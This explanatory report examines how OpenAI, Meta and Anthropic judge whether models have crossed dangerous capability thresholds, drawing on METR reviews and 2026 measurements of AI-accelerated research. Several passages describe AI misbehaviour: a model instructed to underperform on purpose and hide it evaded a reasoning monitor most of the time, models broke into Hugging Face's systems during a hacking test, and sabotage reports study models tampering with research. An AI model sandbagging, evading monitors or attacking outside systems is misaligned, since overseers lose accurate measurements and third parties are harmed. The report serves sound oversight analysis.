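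OpenAI is also considering retiring the last two tests, which may be saturated. Without them, Astra would be above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. The framework has no rule for whether one out of two, or three out of four, is enough. All four tests compare Astra with experts, but the High threshold is about what a novice could do with Astra's help. To connect the two, OpenAI hypothesises that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack. It says further laboratory trials may change its conclusion.

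OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity a few months after ChatGPT agent. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cyber, again as a precaution. OpenAI's tests for that level included hacking puzzles known as "capture the flag" and CVE-Bench, a set of known software vulnerabilities to exploit. It published no formula for turning the results into a verdict. The High label required safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale use inside the company, against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. By September both tests were saturated and OpenAI had retired them.

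### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gives no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model used tools, including during training and testing.

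On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named it the first Critical model. By then it had more evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks.
- Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model on a new set of 20 V8 flaws that had become public more recently, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
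- In tests supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke into a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system, using flaws that nobody had known about.

The perfect score is the weakest of these results because Astra may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. The expert-led tests are much closer to the threshold. Astra took 29 hours to break an initial version of the browser, which turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts gave it no ideas or direction.

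Other evidence pointed the other way. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' successes than to Irregular's failures, which is reasonable, since tests can't establish the limit of what a model can do. Still, one browser and one operating system are a small sample for a threshold that requires "many" hardened systems. OpenAI quoted both conditions for Critical without saying which one Astra met. Its plain-language summary, that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", resembles the first condition but omits the requirement that the flaws be of all severity levels. Someone applying the definition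 strictly could have reached a different verdict from the same tests.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The published text sets out controls for High but not for Critical. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It released Astra on 3 September and limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. OpenAI says its safeguards were sufficient by then. Outsiders can read its list of safeguards but have no published Critical standard to compare it with.

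### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

The burden of proof can decide whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the advisory group believes there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed. If someone has to show that it has probably crossed, the verdict is "not crossed". If someone has to show that the chance is below 5%, the group must treat the model as though it had crossed.

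The right burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, it makes sense to add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21. If it is only twice as bad, the chance has to be above 1 in 3. OpenAI's framework contains no such figure and doesn't assign the burden to either side.

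At the High threshold, OpenAI has in practice put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. Precaution there means adding safeguards, and the release can go ahead. Critical requires a halt, which is far more disruptive. OpenAI chose a middle course on 7 August, pausing only the work that fell short of its new controls. The framework allows this because it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that have. Within 25 days, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding, which Google had not done in its public summary on Gemini 4 Argon.

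The burden also determines how much a low score counts. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology after it scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests for that level. Any weighting of the four results would have given the same answer. However, three of the tests were new, and OpenAI calls their thresholds preliminary and difficult to set.

A low score is also only convincing if the model tried to do well. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment doesn't show that Astra holds back on its own, but it does weaken any case that relies on test scores to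 rule out a dangerous capability.

### The rewrite

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But it classified Astra as Critical under the old version, two weeks after announcing that it would write a new one.

The announcement followed the July incident, in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. The framework focuses on release decisions, but this harm happened before any release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company wasn't monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

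Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said the rewrite was already in progress on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that day, promised a framework that would cover monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security together, during training as well as at release. OpenAI had already made some changes. For its most capable models, staff must now respond to serious alerts during training and testing, and are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Again, the burden of proof is on those who say nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

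OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. It also mentions "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These measures substantially change how OpenAI makes decisions, but the 2025 definitions of High and Critical are still the latest available to the public.

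### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also starts with criteria, four in this case, and a risk must meet all of them. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of these influenced its own five. Meta then uses outcome-based thresholds, whereas OpenAI describes an ability. For each "threat scenario" that could lead to a catastrophe, Meta gives examples of the capabilities a model would need to contribute.

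One of the outcomes is large-scale casualties or financial loss from automated attacks on popular software. In this scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws much faster or at much lower cost than a team of human experts, who would need a month or more to find them. The test is whether a model can reliably find and exploit flaws in complex, real-world code.

Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any one scenario, and Critical if continuing to develop it could do so. A model is also Critical if its release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk under its release plan. Meta has no rule for weighing the capabilities within a scenario. For a break-in that causes large losses, its example capabilities are running a whole intrusion autonomously, targeted phishing at scale, writing malware that evades detection, and mapping complex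 networks. Meta doesn't specify whether a model with three of these four would contribute substantially. It also has no fixed set of tests and chooses them according to the model and the latest research, so both the capabilities and the tests are open lists.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model with Astra's abilities is Critical regardless of how the company plans to release it. Under Meta's, the same model might be High if Meta offered it only to vetted security teams, and Critical if Meta published its weights, since nobody can take back published weights or enforce limits on their use. Meta's approach ties the threshold more closely to the actual harm, but it also lets Meta change the verdict by changing the release plan, and makes the verdict depend on Meta's confidence in its own safeguards. That dependence is awkward because Meta describes its thresholds as an assessment of risk before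 safeguards.

Meta's definition of a Critical model includes part of the burden of proof, because a model can qualify by introducing new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". OpenAI has acted on similar uncertainty, but its definitions have no such provision. Meta's required response is less strict, however. Meta may continue developing a Critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and it has to protect the model's weights only as far as technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The security requirement for High models doesn't have that qualification.

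Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the threshold. With each major release, Meta commits to publishing a report that includes test results for comparable models and the reasons for its decision. Readers will be able to see whether a new model scores higher than those models, but they will have no figure for how much higher it must score to count as a substantial contribution.

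## Ruling out a threshold with staff surveys: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using its task count and began comparing its models with a junior researcher. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". People at the company know what such a researcher does day to day, so they can understand the definition. But the job includes work that is hard to test, such as deciding what to do next or realising after three days that a plan won't work.

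A model crosses the next threshold up, AI R&D-5, if it speeds up AI progress enough to fit two average years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic measures progress in "effective compute", which counts both the computation used in training and improvements in algorithms. It estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth is roughly 1,000-fold.

If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to protect its weights to the ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop most attackers other than determined states. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case", an argument that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has made those risks acceptable.

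Version 2 of the policy also assigned the burden of proof, which OpenAI's framework leaves open. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

For a while, Anthropic had an easy way to make that case. It considered it sufficient to show that a model couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, since a model that can't do a day's programming can't do a researcher's whole job. Once a model could do such tasks, this argument no longer worked, and Anthropic had to start testing for the full threshold.

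The policy didn't list the tests for that. Anthropic had stopped listing them because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It had found even the 2023 list hard to follow. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it replaced the original autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, although on one reading it should have changed the policy first.

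### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic reported with Claude Opus 4.5 that it was becoming difficult to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence. By Claude Opus 4.6, most of the autonomy tests were saturated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists five kinds of evidence about Opus 4.6.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| The hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software tasks | 21.24 of 45 solved on average |
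| Internal suite 1: improving machine-learning code and training small models | at or near saturation on most tasks |
| Internal suite 2: scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.613, above the rule-out line of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | none thought the model met the threshold |
| Speed of improvement from one model to the next | relatively steady, with low confidence |

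The report gives a cut-off only for the second internal suite, and Opus 4.6 scored above it. The suite's designer had chosen 0.6, by judgement, as the score that would match an entry-level researcher. Once the model passed that score, Anthropic could no longer use this suite to rule the threshold out. Passing doesn't show that the model could do the job, because the tasks are smaller and better defined than real research.

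Under an "any one" rule, that score alone would have counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic had no such rule, and concluded that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating AI research. It thought the model might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-scoped tasks with clear criteria for success, but not on the rest of the job, for which its main evidence was the opinion of its staff.

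### Asking sixteen colleagues

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act). This question is more cautious than the policy's because it also covers what the model might do soon. Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on "superusers", the staff who relied on its models most. This time it included infrastructure and maintenance staff to get a more representative group. Some of them had used earlier versions of the model but not the final one.

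According to the Risk Report, none of the sixteen respondents believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. They said it couldn't manage its own work through a week-long, ambiguous task, and that it didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They credited it with "raw power" but not taste, and said it was poor at revising a plan when new information came in. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

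These comments are arguably better evidence than the vote because they are much easier to check. They name specific bottlenecks, so someone could design a test around week-long tasks and see whether the staff were right.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that five of the sixteen initially chose an answer other than "unlikely", as Anthropic had disclosed in its system card, the report it published with the model. The final count was zero, after Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

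The Risk Report does not specify how many yes answers would have changed the verdict. If three people had stood by their yes answers, Anthropic could have treated those answers as a warning or as the view of a small minority, and either would have been consistent with its policy.

### "More subjective than we would like"

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it had determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like".

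Anthropic responded by writing sabotage risk reports. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports examine whether a model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with research, code or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic had already tested the format on the models it had deployed by summer 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes that trial as practice for obligations that might come later, and puts the risk at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report with the February statement, and METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the report.

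This was a sensible hedge. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections, and a sabotage report covers much the same ground as the affirmative case, so Anthropic was already doing most of what AI R&D-4 would have required. A mistaken "not crossed" would therefore have done less damage, but treating the model as having crossed the threshold would also have added little to Anthropic's duties. Treating it as crossed would have been the more natural reading of the rules, because the policy put the burden of proof on safety and the model's test score was above the rule-out line.

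### METR's objections to the survey

In its review of the research-automation part of the Risk Report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but rejected Anthropic's reasoning. METR did not think Anthropic's evidence established this, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only that evidence.

One of its main objections was to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same result as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance, yet only the second group's view would support calling the risk "very low". The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. A 40% chance may count as unlikely in ordinary speech, but it is a very high chance of missing a dangerous capability.

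METR also thought that the survey's wording could push people towards a low answer. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the next safety level, and its opening described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could tell which answer the company expected.

The follow-up had a similar flaw, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If five people misread the threshold in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the other, for example by imagining a far more experienced researcher. METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

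Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if 17% of all technical staff thought that the model met the threshold, a random sample of sixteen would have a 5% chance of including none of them. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't fix the more basic problem that the staff might be wrong. Running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made METR doubt that people can judge this effect accurately. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools when the people guessing hadn't used the model for long.

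One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. The accurate summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one didn't say. One answer out of sixteen makes little difference to the total, but the Risk Report's headline result was "none of the participants", and outsiders couldn't have known that this depended partly on Anthropic's interpretation.

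### Full automation is not the only danger

Even a perfect survey would not have ruled out the capability that worries Anthropic, which the Risk Report defines as AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. If staff correctly report that a model can't replace one junior researcher, it can't fully automate a team of senior ones, but it could still dramatically accelerate their work. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. No researcher would have been fully replaced, but progress could be much faster.

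The Risk Report did contain some evidence on acceleration. Anthropic tracks how much extra computation an older model would have needed to match a newer one, and its best estimate was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year. Anthropic had low confidence in this estimate and described the work as early-stage.

METR also found that Anthropic hadn't supported its use of AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other fields, such as weapons or energy. Anthropic's reasoning was that if AI can't yet automate AI research, it can't automate research in those fields either. METR considered this likely but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence on how fast AI is catching up with experts in each field.

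METR was still willing to accept the conclusion because of other evidence. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and by the time of its review the public had been using the model for months without credible reports of it substantially automating any of the sciences in question. Anthropic had also privately shared further evidence, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful but not enough without outside evidence.

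Public use is good evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. If the verdict had been wrong, people would have found out through those same months of use. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence on whether the survey would catch a model that had crossed the threshold.

### Corrections and proposals

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026. The original dealt with the Risk Report as it stood. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would revise the report to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered. METR dropped its objection on that point and a minor one, but kept its objections to the answer options, the wording, the follow-up and the sample size.

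For future surveys, METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how much access each person had to the model and for how long. These changes would take little effort. With percentages, readers could see whether the sixteen people who answered no put the chance at 1% or 40%, and could apply their own standard of proof.

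METR also recommended measurements that might change earlier than staff opinion, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computation it takes to reach a given level of performance) and how much a developer spends on different research inputs. A company can plot both over time without relying on anyone's idea of what a junior researcher does, and an auditor with access to the accounts and training records could check them.

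Measurements such as algorithmic efficiency are more reliable than the survey, but they don't isolate AI's contribution. If efficiency doubled in six months, the cause might be AI, or the company might have hired more researchers or bought more chips. Someone would have to separate these effects and still choose the rate that counts as dangerous. The survey asks directly about AI's contribution, though the answers are unreliable. Using both would be better than using either alone, provided the company says in advance what it will do if the results conflict.

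### Version 3.0 and the end of if-then

Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after its determination on Opus 4.6. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has no entry for a model that can replace a single junior researcher. The policy's threshold for automated research concerns large, top-tier teams. The working test, which is close to the old AI R&D-5 threshold, is whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

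In April, Anthropic clarified that the test meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The difference matters because, by the survey's median estimate, Opus 4.6 had already doubled the productivity of Anthropic's staff.

Version 3.0 of the policy changed the consequences of crossing a threshold more than the thresholds themselves. The old policy consisted of if-then commitments, which could oblige Anthropic to hold a model back. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its argument about how large the risks are and whether the benefits justify them. A separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets public goals for safeguards, but these goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic no longer promises to delay development regardless of what its competitors do, though it still promises to delay in some circumstances, such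 as when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

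Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had done little and that it had come to think a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels, such as protecting model weights against the most capable states.

### Karnofsky and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, led the rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) argues that rigid commitments are only as good as the predictions behind them. If those predictions are wrong, staff spend their effort complying with the letter of a rule that no longer helps, and safety work gets a bad reputation.

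He also describes how the old rules affected Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed AI R&D-5, or the equivalent threshold for biological and chemical weapons, would have forced the company to pause or slow down. That would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked those capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he expects people to write more honest risk assessments when an unwelcome finding doesn't trigger an extreme penalty.

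This is an unusually frank account, from someone inside the process, of how a fixed consequence can distort an open-ended judgement. It doesn't apply directly to Opus 4.6, because crossing AI R&D-4 would have had much milder consequences for Anthropic. A little evidence also supports his prediction. In the first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic accepted that some of its models meet the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, since the company relies on them heavily and gives them extensive access. But this admission required little of Anthropic, because it had already written the argument that the threshold called for.

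Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had told outsiders to hold it to the thresholds. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that people relied on those promises, and that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He welcomes Anthropic's honesty about the change, and few of the critics he discusses wanted the company to keep a bad rule just because it had made it. But he thinks what remains is "no commitments, only statements of intent", so outsiders can only decide whether they trust Anthropic's leaders.

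Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new text forces a company to write a good Risk Report. He expects outsiders to compare the reports and embarrass companies whose reports are poor. Zvi replies, in effect, that the old policy already worked this way in practice, because with Opus 4.6 Anthropic seemed mostly to be deciding whether its own arguments were reasonable. The survey supports his view, since version 2 had a strict burden of proof but Anthropic chose the evidence, the questions and the standard for meeting it. The if-then rule specified what would happen after a threshold was crossed, but not how to determine whether it had been.

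If argued reports replace fixed commitments, it matters who else can examine the arguments. METR caught the missing answer only because Anthropic gave it unpublished material. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it redacted nothing. Under version 3.0, mandatory reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. But a review is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, using the same threshold for automated research that it has to judge in the report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, has been able to request a review without waiting for that decision.

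## Declaring a threshold met: Anthropic's research speed in 2026

Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met its threshold for automated research. In August it had reported that its progress was speeding up "by less than a factor of 2", and the threshold requires a factor of 2. Between those dates, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data and concluded that progress had probably become about twice as fast. The required factor didn't change during those months, but how to measure the speed-up, what to compare it with, and whether a forecast could count remained open.

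### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is to have models that could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. A model that could do everything except decide which project to pursue next would not qualify. This is a far higher standard than the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6 in February, when it compared the model with a single entry-level researcher.

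The second route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It covers the case METR raised in its review of the February report, in which people still set the direction of research but AI does enough of the rest to make progress much faster. All of the following must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The rate is double that of two separate baselines: the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
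- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- Even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

Either route is enough to meet the threshold, but the second counts only if all its conditions are met. The policy lists no required evidence for either route. The second route includes an exact number, but the policy doesn't prescribe a way to measure it. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

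### What counts as double

Anthropic defines a doubling as a year that brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In its example, a baseline year brings three times the compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, a year brings two such gains, which multiply to 81-fold (9 × 9).

That is a much higher standard than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.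 Even if he is right, his estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

Nobody can observe the first baseline, the rate of progress without AI's help, because AI is already helping. Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be progressing with its current staff and chips but without its current models. The second baseline is historical and has to cover at least three generations of models.

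Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the April text, compared progress only with what was expected, and Anthropic had added the historical baseline by July. In April, it was also enough that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas by July this had to seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic would expect a capability index to rise by 15 points a year without AI's help, but the index once rose by 20 points a year over three generations. A rise of 32 points a year would count as a doubling under the April text, but the rise would have to be 40 under the July text.

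A good argument for the change is that ordinary progress can look like a doubling when compared with a slow period. But Anthropic raised the threshold as its models were getting close to it, in the same few months that it rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons.

The automation condition sets a low standard of proof, since it only has to be "plausible" that automation played a substantial part. It adds nothing to the first baseline if Anthropic has correctly estimated the rate of progress without AI, because the whole difference between that rate and the actual one is then AI's contribution. It matters for the historical baseline, because progress could be twice as fast as in the past for reasons unrelated to AI.

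### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

| Indicator | What Anthropic reported | Cut-off in the policy |
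|---|---|---|
| Task-based tests of research ability | the best ones are saturated | none |
| Merged code written by Claude | a "large majority" | none |
| Speed of internal research | significantly faster with AI, but probably not twice as fast | none |
| Leading indicators of the pace of AI progress | faster "by less than a factor of 2" | a factor of 2 |

The first three could not have settled whether the threshold was met. Saturated tests can no longer help rule the threshold out, but they don't show that a model has crossed it. The share of code Claude writes is also hard to interpret, because even if Claude wrote all of Anthropic's code, progress might still depend on how quickly people think of experiments worth running, or on how many chips are free to run them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its research was not yet moving twice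 as fast as it would without AI, but the policy distinguishes researchers' productivity from the pace of AI progress.

The fourth indicator is the only one that Anthropic could compare directly with a number in its policy. "Less than a factor of 2" puts the acceleration below the cut-off but doesn't show how far below. The speed-up could be 1.1 or 1.99. The February survey had the same flaw because its lowest option covered anything under 50%.

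*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares Anthropic's statements on the threshold. According to the article, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up during 2025, but it believed that its models had since been "a key factor" in keeping progress fast.

### METR's figure of 1.97

METR, which had access to a private version of the August report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold.

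Zinner writes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Anthropic's public wording was therefore accurate, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

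The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, it separates a rise of 29.55 points a year from one of 30. Dating one model a few weeks earlier or leaving out one benchmark could have put the result on the other side of 2. A precise cut-off doesn't help much when the estimate is this close to it, because the verdict depends on choices about method that the policy leaves open.

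Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Someone who puts the chance at 35% could agree with them and still call a crossing plausible. How a policy should treat a 35% chance depends on where it puts the burden of proof. Version 2 put the burden on the claim that a model was below the threshold, so a plausible crossing would probably have been enough to treat the threshold as met. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if it determines that it has. The same evidence and beliefs can therefore lead to opposite results under the two versions.

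### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's other publication that day covers a longer investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

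The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum commenter who redrew METR's graph, gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

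The result depends on which models and methods go into the calculation.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The range across METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
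| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, raised the estimate above the one in the Haiku card. Zvi acknowledges that someone who uses only public models could still argue that Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, brought a jump but no lasting change of pace. An outsider therefore can't reproduce METR's result from the models that Anthropic sells.

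METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the threshold is further away than it appears from the figure of 1.9.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. If models have improved faster at programming problems with a right answer than at loosely defined work, the index overstates the acceleration that the policy is about. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that the index could also understate it. According to METR, scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, although AI is now solving problems that mathematicians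 had failed to solve for decades.

### A jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the same scores show a smaller speed-up, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If scores jump by 10 points and then rise at the old rate, a straight line fitted through them will be steeper than the old one even though the pace hasn't changed. After allowing for the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times the earlier rate, as Rodriguez reports.

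dprkay makes a similar argument but gets a higher number. A jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well. In dprkay's view METR has shown that a jump alone can't explain the scores, but not that the slope has doubled.

These are serious objections to using the index by itself. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. Rodriguez writes that METR also redid the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and that almost every version still came out at around 2. But if the stronger evidence is secret, the public argument is about the weaker evidence, and on that evidence 1.4, 1.63 and 1.9 are all defensible, and all are below 2.

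### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 80% estimate as tentative. Most of the reasoning behind the estimate is redacted. The published evidence includes interviews with researchers about how much faster they work, and the timing of the acceleration, which began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

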